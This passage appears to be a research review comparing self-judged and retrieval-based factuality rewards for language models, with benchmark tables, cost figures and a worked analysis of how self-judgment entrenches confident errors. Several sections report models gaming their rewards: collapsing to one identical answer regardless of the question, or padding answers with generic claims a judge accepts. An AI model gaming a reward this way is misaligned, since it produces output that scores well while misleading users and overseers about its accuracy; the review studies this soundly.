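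The FActScore reward also measures only precision, yet responses from the policy trained on it did not shrink in the same way. It is unclear why responses shrank under the P(True) reward. One possibility is that a model's confidence is high for a few central facts and falls quickly after them, so every further claim lowers the average. Retrieval supports many secondary facts that the model rates as doubtful, so stopping early raises the FActScore reward less.

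KLCF has a better overall balance than the other two rewards, but much of its recall comes from the checklist, which they lack. The scorer-only run is closer to a fair comparison with P(True), since both rate single claims without reading documents. It scored 17.6 points higher than P(True) on the biographies and 7.5 to 15.7 points higher on precision in the other tests. Training the scorer on Wikipedia verdicts therefore seems to help a lot.

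The scorer also beat the FActScore reward by 14.8 points on the FActScore test, which is stranger because a reward nearly identical to the test metric should be hard to beat on that metric. A trained scorer may give a smoother signal than a search that sometimes misses the right page, but search noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The FActScore run gained only 8 points, while Chen and colleagues gained 24.7 points of VeriScore precision from a precision-only reward on a smaller model, so the FActScore baseline was probably far from the best such a reward can do.

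The second table starts from the model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason, again at 14 billion parameters.

| Reward, from the distilled model | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Factory precision | Factory recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 76.0 | 40.3 | 28.6 | 13.8 |
| Intuitor | 52.7 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 77.4 | 39.7 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
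| FActScore | 57.6 | 64.7 | 47.2 | 78.0 | 40.6 | 35.1 | 14.3 |
| FActScore plus number of claims | 53.9 | 56.8 | 61.6 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| KLCF | 55.7 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 38.3 | 22.1 |

Here the FActScore reward scored highest on the biographies and on LongWiki precision. Intuitor, which rewards certainty about each next word without evaluating claims, gained 4 points on the biographies and almost 5 on LongWiki precision without losing recall. Its gains on LongFact and Factory are within noise, because an average over 250 answers has a standard error of about two points if precision varies between answers as much as assumed for RLFH.

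The most informative row adds the number of claims to the FActScore reward. This closes most of the gap in recall, though KLCF still leads by 1.8 to 2.9 points on the four precision measures. So when both rewards encourage detail, searching during training and using a scorer trained beforehand give similar results. Li and colleagues did not test this reward starting from the base model, where KLCF's lead over plain FActScore looks largest.

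Offline training did a little worse than on-policy training with the same signals. On the biographies, DPO reached 53.0% with FActScore labels, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training, and 54.9% with KLCF's rewards, compared with 55.7%.

The tables leave out F1@K because some published values are inconsistent with the precision and recall published alongside them. As the paper defines it, an answer's F1 is never higher than the midpoint of its precision and recall, so the average F1 can't be higher than the midpoint of average precision and average recall. But KLCF's LongWiki F1 from the distilled model is 65.1%, and the midpoint of its precision and recall is 63.0%. Either at least one of the three figures is wrong, or they cover different sets of answers.

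### Whom the set-up favours

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the claims in all four tests. It used passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, except in LongWiki, which has its own collection of documents. The same model and Wikipedia copy had produced the verdicts used to train KLCF's scorer, select its checklist facts, and choose the pairs for DPO with FActScore labels.

The shared evaluator favours KLCF and the FActScore rewards over P(True) and Intuitor in two ways. First, if the 72-billion-parameter judge tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, KLCF's scorer learns to accept it too, and the policy gets credit for it in the test. Second, the test counts a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. KLCF's checklist contains only facts that Wikipedia confirmed, so its policy learns to write facts that the test can confirm, whereas P(True) doesn't steer its policy towards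 them. The shared evaluator is less likely to explain KLCF's lead over the FActScore reward, because both had access to the same kind of verdict.

LongWiki partly controls for a bias towards the shared Wikipedia copy, since its documents are different. P(True) did comparatively well there, with higher precision than full KLCF, but trailed both rivals on the biographies, as one would expect from such a bias. But the scorer-only run had by far the highest precision on LongWiki too, so the scorer had learned more than the contents of one index. The same model judged all the answers, and no one has checked them by hand. Tian and colleagues put the cost of an earlier human check at about $2,000 for 505 biographies, which is affordable compared with the training runs.

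The comparison also involved unequal tuning. Li and colleagues tried six weightings of KLCF's rewards and reported the one with the best balance on the same benchmarks that appear in the main table. With equal weights and training from the base model, KLCF scored 55.7% on the biographies, less than a percentage point above the FActScore reward. They report no such search for the rival rewards, and they ran Intuitor with settings from a paper on mathematics.

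The appendix on baselines also leaves out the P(True) run. The only description is that it uses P(True) "to refine factual precision". The paper doesn't specify whether training was offline or on-policy, whether a frozen copy or the current policy gave the probabilities, or whether the judge had the tuning that produced most of Zhang and colleagues' gain on biographies. A plain, overconfident P(True) would be a weak version of the method. The row is evidence that some form of P(True) raises precision and shortens answers, but it can't support a firm ranking against retrieval.

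### Both retrieval rewards, run again in 2026

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, trains five starting models with each of the two main retrieval-backed rewards, Meta's VeriScore formula and the binary reward for contradicting none of the retrieved evidence. It does not test a self-judged reward. GPT-5 extracted and judged the claims in the tests. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in per cent.

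| Starting model | Precision before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Recall@K before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

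The self-judged and retrieval-checked rewards produced almost identical results, never more than 0.7 points apart on average F1@K. Neither reward improved precision much. The Llama models gained 10 to 13 points of recall, while the Qwen models gained very little on any measure.

The original studies reported much better results. Chen and colleagues raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 23 points on average and by 33 points on Factory-Hard, but in the 2026 rerun, precision on Factory-Hard fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The binary reward originally raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from about 24% to 54%, but in the rerun precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

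Different judges explain why the untrained models start at such different levels, but they don't explain the missing gains as easily. The precision-based reward once added 23 points to this model's precision, so it probably didn't work as designed in the rerun, where precision stayed the same. The detail term in Meta's formula doesn't fully explain the missing gains either. When Chen and colleagues raised its weight tenfold to 0.1, the policy wrote 44.2 supported claims per answer and still had a precision of 67.0%, 22 points above the start. The baseline description in *Only Say What You Know* gives the formulas but no values for their weights or the KL penalty, so a reader can't tell whether the reruns were well tuned.

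The paper's own method, in which the model marks its reasoning steps as reliable or not, raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points on all five models. Its training and evaluation also overlap, because VeriScore and GPT-5 produced the training targets and graded the results. This overlap probably favors the proposed method again. These results are decent evidence that the two retrieval rewards perform alike when one team runs both, but weak evidence that either of them fails.

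### What the checking costs

In the KLCF timings, one training step on 16 H100 GPUs takes about 212 seconds: 35 for generating answers, 127 for computing the reward and 50 for other work. With FActScore as the reward, scoring takes 1,056 seconds and the whole step 1,141. KLCF's reward is therefore 8.3 times faster to compute, and its whole step is 5.4 times faster. Li and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 5.4-fold saving to the reward computation.

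Those timings leave out the preparation, which takes about 20 hours on four H100s. The 14B training set has 13,230 prompts, so two passes at 64 prompts per step take about 413 steps. KLCF would take 24 hours for these steps and FActScore 131 hours. With preparation included, a single KLCF run takes 44 hours, about a third of FActScore's time. The time KLCF saves in training equals its preparation time after 78 steps. In Li and colleagues' example of a 100-step run, KLCF saves 25.8 hours of training, or about 6 hours after subtracting the preparation.

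KLCF does less retrieval and does it before training. For the 14B model, this meant checking about 693,000 claims against Wikipedia. A FActScore reward over the same 413 steps, with eight answers per prompt and about 52 searches per answer, would need about 11 million searches, or 16 times as many. Li and colleagues say that the prepared material can be reused for other model sizes. That would save money, but it is hard to reconcile with the method's premise, because the checklist and scorer are meant to capture what one base model knows. Li and colleagues also built separate ones for the 7B, 14B and 32B models.

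They also timed three rewards on 50 answers, using two H100s and replacing the judges in FActScore and VeriScore with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Reward | Searches per answer | Tokens read per answer | Seconds per answer, in series | Seconds per answer, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 55,666 | 198 | 10.6 |
| VeriScore | 33 | 335,910 | 235 | 10.9 |
| KLCF | 0 | 1,458 | 57 | 2.0 |

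Of these figures, the token counts carry over best to other setups because they depend least on hardware. VeriScore processes about 230 times as much text as KLCF, and most of that text is search results.

Meta's parallel version of VeriScore cuts checking time to under five seconds per answer. To run it, Chen and colleagues needed eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 H100s, in addition to 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generating answers. The checking alone used twice as many GPUs as the whole KLCF training run.

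These timings are not directly comparable. The FActScore reward takes 1,056 seconds per KLCF step, or about 2 seconds for each of the step's 512 answers, which makes it look more than twice as fast as Meta's accelerated VeriScore. But Meta's figure is the time to verify one answer, and its cluster can verify many at once. The judges also differ in size and the answers in length, and the FActScore timing assumes an outside search service with network delays and rate limits. A FActScore reward might well be faster if it used the local Wikipedia index that Li and colleagues had for their evaluation.

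These comparisons have no equivalent timings for P(True) or Intuitor. Intuitor should add almost no compute, since it reuses probabilities that the model already computes. P(True) still needs a model to extract the claims, then one short call for each. RLFH doesn't need GPUs for a separate judge, but it still has to search Wikipedia and generate its verdicts.

Training also changes how much compute each later answer takes, which adds up in a heavily used model. KLCF's outputs grew from around 100 tokens to about 700 as the policy learned to cover its checklist. The method in *Only Say What You Know* instead cut Qwen3-8B's time per answer from 58.5 to 36.6 seconds, mainly by making the final answers 63% shorter, but recall fell by three to six points depending on the variant.

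## Whether self-judgment strengthens the model's existing errors

Own-knowledge scoring takes little compute because it skips the search, but the search is the step most likely to turn up evidence against a false claim that the policy rates as probably true. Without it, training may make such claims more frequent. The usual training objective is simple enough to work out exactly when this happens.

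### Where the training objective leads

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, π(y) the probability that the trained policy gives to it, and r(y) the answer's reward. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

while adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps, which requires r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

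π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) over all answers. In words, training starts from how often the reference model gives each answer, multiplies that by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β makes the factor steep. Whether an answer is true matters only if it affects the reward.

Suppose users ask what year Alan Turing was born. The reference model gives the wrong answer, 1911, half the time and the right one, 1912, 30% of the time. In the other 20%, it hedges and names no exact year. The table shows what training leads to with β = 0.2 if the reward is the judge's rating of the answer.

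| Answer | Before training | Self-judge, confident error: rating | After | Self-judge, guess: rating | After | Correct external check: rating | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 (wrong) | 50% | 0.8 | 85% | 0.2 | 23% | 0 | 1% |
| 1912 (right) | 30% | 0.4 | 7% | 0.4 | 37% | 1 | 94% |
| Hedge | 20% | 0.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 41% | 0.5 | 5% |

In the confident case, the wrong answer's weight grows from 0.5 to 27.3, a factor of exp(0.8/0.2), or 54.6. The right answer ends at 0.3 × 7.4 = 2.2 and the hedge at 0.2 × 12.2 = 2.4, so the wrong answer has 85% of the total of 32.0. The second case differs only in that the judge has low confidence in the wrong answer, whose share falls to 23%. Own-knowledge scoring therefore reduces guesses but strengthens confident errors.

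An answer becomes more frequent when its rating exceeds β × log Z, which is 0.69 in the confident case and 0.36 in the guessing case. The hedge has a rating of 0.5 in both cases, so it becomes less frequent in the first and more frequent in the second. If the judge can't tell the two years apart and rates both 0.8, the odds between them stay at 5 to 3. Both years still become more frequent as the hedge becomes less frequent, and the wrong year rises from 50% to 59%.

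Average precision can improve even as self-judgment strengthens the model's existing errors. If a well-calibrated judge rates 100 claims at 0.8, 80 are true and 20 are false. Training makes all 100 more frequent and removes the claims the judge doubts, most of which are false. Measured precision would rise, but the policy would repeat the 20 false claims more often than before.

The size of the effect depends on β and on the length of the answer. In the confident case, the probability of the wrong year reaches 59% with β = 1 and 99.9% with β = 0.05. Without the penalty, which Li and colleagues dropped for their main runs, the best policy always gives the top-rated answer, and only the limited number of training steps keeps the model from reaching that policy. Long answers weaken the effect. If the reward is the mean rating of 30 claims, choosing 1911 over 1912 changes it by only 0.4/30, which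 multiplies the odds by 1.07, compared with 7.4 when the year is the whole answer. Averaging also weakens a correct external check, so it slows entrenchment without reversing it.

### Guesses or confident errors

How much this matters depends on which kind of error is more common. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare hallucinating models to students who guess on a hard exam, because training and evaluation reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. If most errors are such guesses, a self-judge could remove many of them. But they also argue that hallucinations arise where a model can't distinguish false statements from facts. A judge with the same knowledge would then rate both alike, as in the example where both years get 0.8.

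Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, define a delusion as a wrong answer given with abnormally high confidence. They found delusions to be common across several model families and sizes, and harder than ordinary hallucinations to override by fine-tuning or by asking the model to reflect on its answer. The resistance to reflection matters more here, because asking a model whether its own claim is true is a form of reflection, and P(True) would reward the errors that survive it.

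Post-training may also create confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares confidence in base models and their post-trained versions. It argues that preference training concentrates probability on fewer answers to factual questions, which turns uncertain errors into near-certain ones. The paper doesn't test self-judged factuality rewards, but FactTune and Self-Alignment for Factuality both used preference training, so a model that judges its own claims after such training may have more confident errors to approve than the base model did.

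### Long training against the model's own majority answer

The best evidence about long training runs comes from mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. The reward never used the true answers. They trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those collections.

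With two of the three collections, the method at first matched the best test accuracy of training on true answers, and with all three its peak was roughly double the starting model's accuracy. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what training on true answers finally reached, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training went beyond two passes through a set of 12,000 easier problems.

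Shafayat and colleagues, using a KL coefficient of only 0.001, found that accuracy fell just as the self-reward jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This maximizes the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-3B model was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem and earned full reward for both, although its reasoning contained the correct results, 68.4 grams of sucrose and a formula for a wheel's top speed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three more Qwen models trained by majority vote. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes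 a large comparison in which every reward based on the model's own outputs eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

This collapse differs from the entrenchment of a false birth year. Collapse gives every question the same answer, while entrenchment makes the model's most likely answer to each question more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under majority voting on a single prompt, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1, even if that answer is wrong. Shafayat and colleagues came close to observing this when they trained directly on a test set of 30 problems. Accuracy stayed high, but for nearly every problem the model's samples came to agree on one answer. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they receive the same reward, so training cannot correct a wrong answer.

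A factuality reward would probably not lead the policy to answer "0" to every question, because a judge still has to rate claims in readable text. The policy is more likely to pad its answers with general statements that any judge accepts, as Chen and colleagues saw. Entrenchment carries over more directly, since it only requires that the model already favours an answer and is rewarded for it.

The reward's overall accuracy can hide this problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the majority was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and so correctly received no reward. *TRUER* (2026) found that when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained, most reward errors throughout training, and 82% of those in the final stage, were rewards for wrong answers. A P(True) judge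 could similarly be right about most claims in a biography, yet make nearly all its mistakes by approving false claims that the policy already favours.

### Whether wrong rewards cancel out

The worked case may exaggerate the danger. Every question in a batch changes the same weights, but the formula treats each question separately, as if training could adjust the answer about Turing without affecting anything else. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own reward contributed less than 1% of the change in its answer. The rest came from the other questions.

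A wrong reward then matters only if many wrong rewards push the weights in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the update under majority voting and the update under true answers, which is 1 if the two have the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. After a correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models they tested. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

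They also deliberately corrupted the true rewards to test whether the number of mistakes or their pattern matters. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at 1.01. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29, and at about 30% the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

This result gives own-knowledge scoring only limited support. Majority voting errs only on questions where the majority is wrong, and those errors had little in common, whereas P(True) rewards confident claims on every question, which is a shared pattern. Wilson and colleagues also tested rewards of this type and found that they did not fully match the correct direction. Intuitor's cosine with that direction was 0.90 on one small Qwen model, or 0.97 after a correction for answer length, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models with the same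 correction. They did not test P(True), so I infer that it belongs in this group from how it works.

Facts also differ from mathematics in how much training on one question helps with another. Better algebra on one problem helps with the next, which is probably why other questions could repair a wrong majority. Training on a biography of Marie Curie doesn't teach the model when Turing was born, though it can teach habits that carry over to other biographies, such as leaving out dates that seem doubtful or stating familiar ones firmly. The cancellation argument therefore gives some reason to expect that its own reward won't quickly strengthen a single false date, but little reason to expect that training will correct the date.

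Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions and on prompts that training revisits until errors accumulate. Their runs were short, with most measurements ending at step 20, and had no KL penalty. Even so, training on true answers did better than training on majority votes. On 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority voting and to 84.5% with true answers.

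### A changing judge, a frozen copy and an unrelated model

A judge that changes with the policy can strengthen the model's errors further with each round of training. Suppose the reward for each year is how often the model gives it, as in the counting methods. With the same starting shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and β = 0.2, training on a frozen copy's counts raises the wrong year's share to 76%. If the trained policy then does the counting, the reward for the wrong year rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and its share rises to 96% after the second round and 99% after the third. The KL penalty is measured against the original model in every round, so the increase after the first round comes entirely from the change in the judge.

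A frozen copy stops this loop because its ratings never change. This limits the damage to errors the starting model already had, provided the reference model also stays fixed. If a designer resets the reference to the newly trained policy and trains again on the same ratings, the two rounds together have the same effect as one round with half the β. In the confident case, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 85% to 97%.

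*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that adapt to test questions, shows that with a fixed penalty and a majority-vote reward, repeated exact optimisation stops changing the answers after the first update. The model's top answer can change only through an unlucky sample of votes, and the paper bounds the chance of this. A wrong top answer with a clear lead over the others therefore tends to stay.

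Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a frozen model or the current policy is the better judge. Shafayat and colleagues trained against stored majority answers from the untrained model, which made training much more stable with about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, delivered far less of the correct update. Intuitor also did better with the current policy's scores than with a frozen scorer's, although *Checking the Checkers* reports that rewards based on the current policy's certainty collapsed in longer runs in other experiments.

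Part of the disagreement may come from what stays frozen. A stored answer such as "1912" gives the policy nothing to exploit, because a response either matches it or doesn't. A frozen scorer rates whatever text the policy writes, including text unlike anything the starting model produced, so the policy can learn to write text that the scorer overrates. A frozen P(True) judge is also a scorer, although it is harder to exploit when it rates extracted claims instead of whole texts. In RLFH, where every judge reads Wikipedia passages, using the current policy instead of a frozen copy as the judge changed the average score by about one point at most.

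An unrelated judge may still share the trained model's errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with three wrong options per question, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On another, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

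Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. On the second leaderboard, each of these similarities was associated with about seven points more agreement. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Judging by these averages, replacing a related model with an equally capable one from a different company and architecture would remove only a modest part of the shared errors.

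Kim and colleagues also had the most accurate model from each company or family judge the others by comparing their answers with its own, which is close to having a second model score claims from its own knowledge. Each judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it couldn't recognise right answers it didn't know. The Meta and KLCF training set-ups resemble the case where judges overrated weaker models, since a large model judges a small one from the same company, though both give the larger model evidence to read.

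Polling several models doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The law results are more relevant to false claims, because forecasting depends on surprises as well as knowledge.

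An outside judge can still help when it is more accurate than the policy on a claim. If it rates 1911 at 0.2 where the policy would have rated it 0.8, the probability of the wrong year falls to 23% instead of rising to 85%. These studies measured multiple choice and forecasts, so how often this happens for confident errors in long answers is an open question.

### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers could collect false claims from the starting model and sort them by its confidence in them. They could then train one copy with an own-knowledge reward and another with a retrieval-based one, and count how often each still makes the confident false claims. No published study of factuality training appears to have done this. The comparisons of P(True) with other rewards report average precision and recall, which can improve even as confident errors become more common.

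*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) has the nearest design. It takes a false statement from the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and compares the model's recall of it just before the update at that point with its recall at later checkpoints. It also tracks false statements from held-out questions, for which the model gets no reward, to help separate the effect of rewarding a particular text from general drift. But the reward depends on the final answer, so a false statement can gain probability because it appeared on the way to a correct result. The paper doesn't show what happens when the same model rates each claim.

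An average score can hide a loss of factual support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical model with rewards for correct final answers only. The model's correctness score rose by 0.60 and its factual support score fell by 0.43, yet its combined score rose from 3.42 to 3.65. The reward was not self-judged, but the same measurement problem applies to any factuality paper that reports one combined score.

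### What the KLCF and RLFH papers concede

Wen and colleagues warn that a self-judging model may validate its own errors, and that people could then find its answers difficult or impossible to check. They also mention inner alignment, the problem of a model that appears to behave correctly but has learned different aims from the intended ones. They call for more research on combining self-judgment with human oversight, and list mistakes in automatic fact-checking as a separate limitation. Their own judge reads Wikipedia passages, so their warning about self-judgment applies more strongly to methods that use no passages.

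Li and colleagues acknowledge that KLCF keeps the policy within what the base model knows, so training could reinforce errors in that knowledge. They reply that the truthfulness reward model learned from verdicts based on Wikipedia and can therefore correct some errors. They add that KLCF aims to make a model express honestly what it has already learned, without teaching it new facts. They describe the result as a trade-off between honesty and correctness, and suggest adding retrieval or human-labelled data where correctness matters more.

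The first reply is partly right, but the way KLCF builds its rewards shows the reply's limits. Li and colleagues sample eight answers to each training question from the base model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and put the important supported ones on a checklist. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a question had about 38 supported claims on average and 11 checklist items. Suppose one of eight sampled biographies of Turing gives his birth year as 1912 and the others give 1911. The correct year can then go on the checklist, and a policy that writes 1911 loses reward for contradicting it, which corrects an error the model makes most of the time.

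If all eight biographies give 1911, the correct year never reaches the checklist, and the scorer is the only defence. Its training data may include this claim marked as refuted, because they come from the same questions that the policy trains on. For a false claim about a person outside those questions, the scorer has to rely on its own knowledge, which it mostly shares with the policy. Li and colleagues also exclude claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle from the scorer's training. The labels therefore correct errors that were common in the checked sample, and the protection probably weakens as the policy moves to other subjects. Plain P(True), which scores claims from the model's own knowledge without such labels, has neither defence.

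The distinction in the second reply is fair. A model that states 1911 because its weights favour 1911 is wrong without misrepresenting what it has learned, and a reward based only on the model's own knowledge can't be expected to correct the error. But Li and colleagues measure success almost entirely by correctness, using FActScore and similar tests, so the model's honesty doesn't excuse errors that count against it on those tests.

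Training on self-judgment can also make the model less honest. In the worked case, the model rates the wrong year 0.8, which allows a one-in-five chance of error. After training, it states that year 85% of the time and hedges only 8% of the time, down from 20%. Its answers have become more certain although it has no new information. A reward for honesty would need to value a hedge according to how doubtful the claim is, which a mean of claim ratings doesn't do. The two replies are also in tension. When the scorer penalises a claim that Wikipedia refutes but the base model rates as true, it rewards the policy for withholding that claim. This helps correctness, but it shows that KLCF is not purely a method for honest expression.

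### Errors that come with retrieval

With retrieval, errors in the reward come from the search engine, the sources and the judge rather than from the policy's own confident mistakes. Most often, the search misses a relevant page. Suppose it finds nothing about Turing's birth year and the judge gives 0 to both years and 0.5 to the hedge. With the same β of 0.2, the hedge rises from 20% to 75%, the wrong year falls to 15%, and the right year falls from 30% to 9%. The policy now rarely gives the right year, but it has not become more confident in the wrong one.

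The analysis by Wilson and colleagues suggests that if a search regularly fails on obscure people or non-English subjects, the harm adds up across questions. Scoring claims by the model's own knowledge may have a similar bias, because models also tend to be less sure of obscure facts, but retrieval adds the gaps in the particular documents it searches.

A verifier that accepts unsupported claims causes the opposite problem. If it approves both years with a rating of 1, the wrong year rises from 50% to 61% and the hedge almost disappears. The false support rates of current verifiers show that such approvals are not rare. The problem is worst where the web repeats the misconception, because the model probably learned the error from the same text, and a query built from the false claim tends to find pages that agree with it. Retrieval is then much less independent of the policy's knowledge than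 it looks.

An imperfect outside check can still help. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which a verifier with a precision of only 25 to 39% adjusted the weight of each vote. Training with these weights beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verifier to discard answers made results worse. In another study, supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Both studies used reasoning tasks. For factual claims, they suggest using searches to check the claims that the policy rates highly, since its low ratings already remove many of the others.
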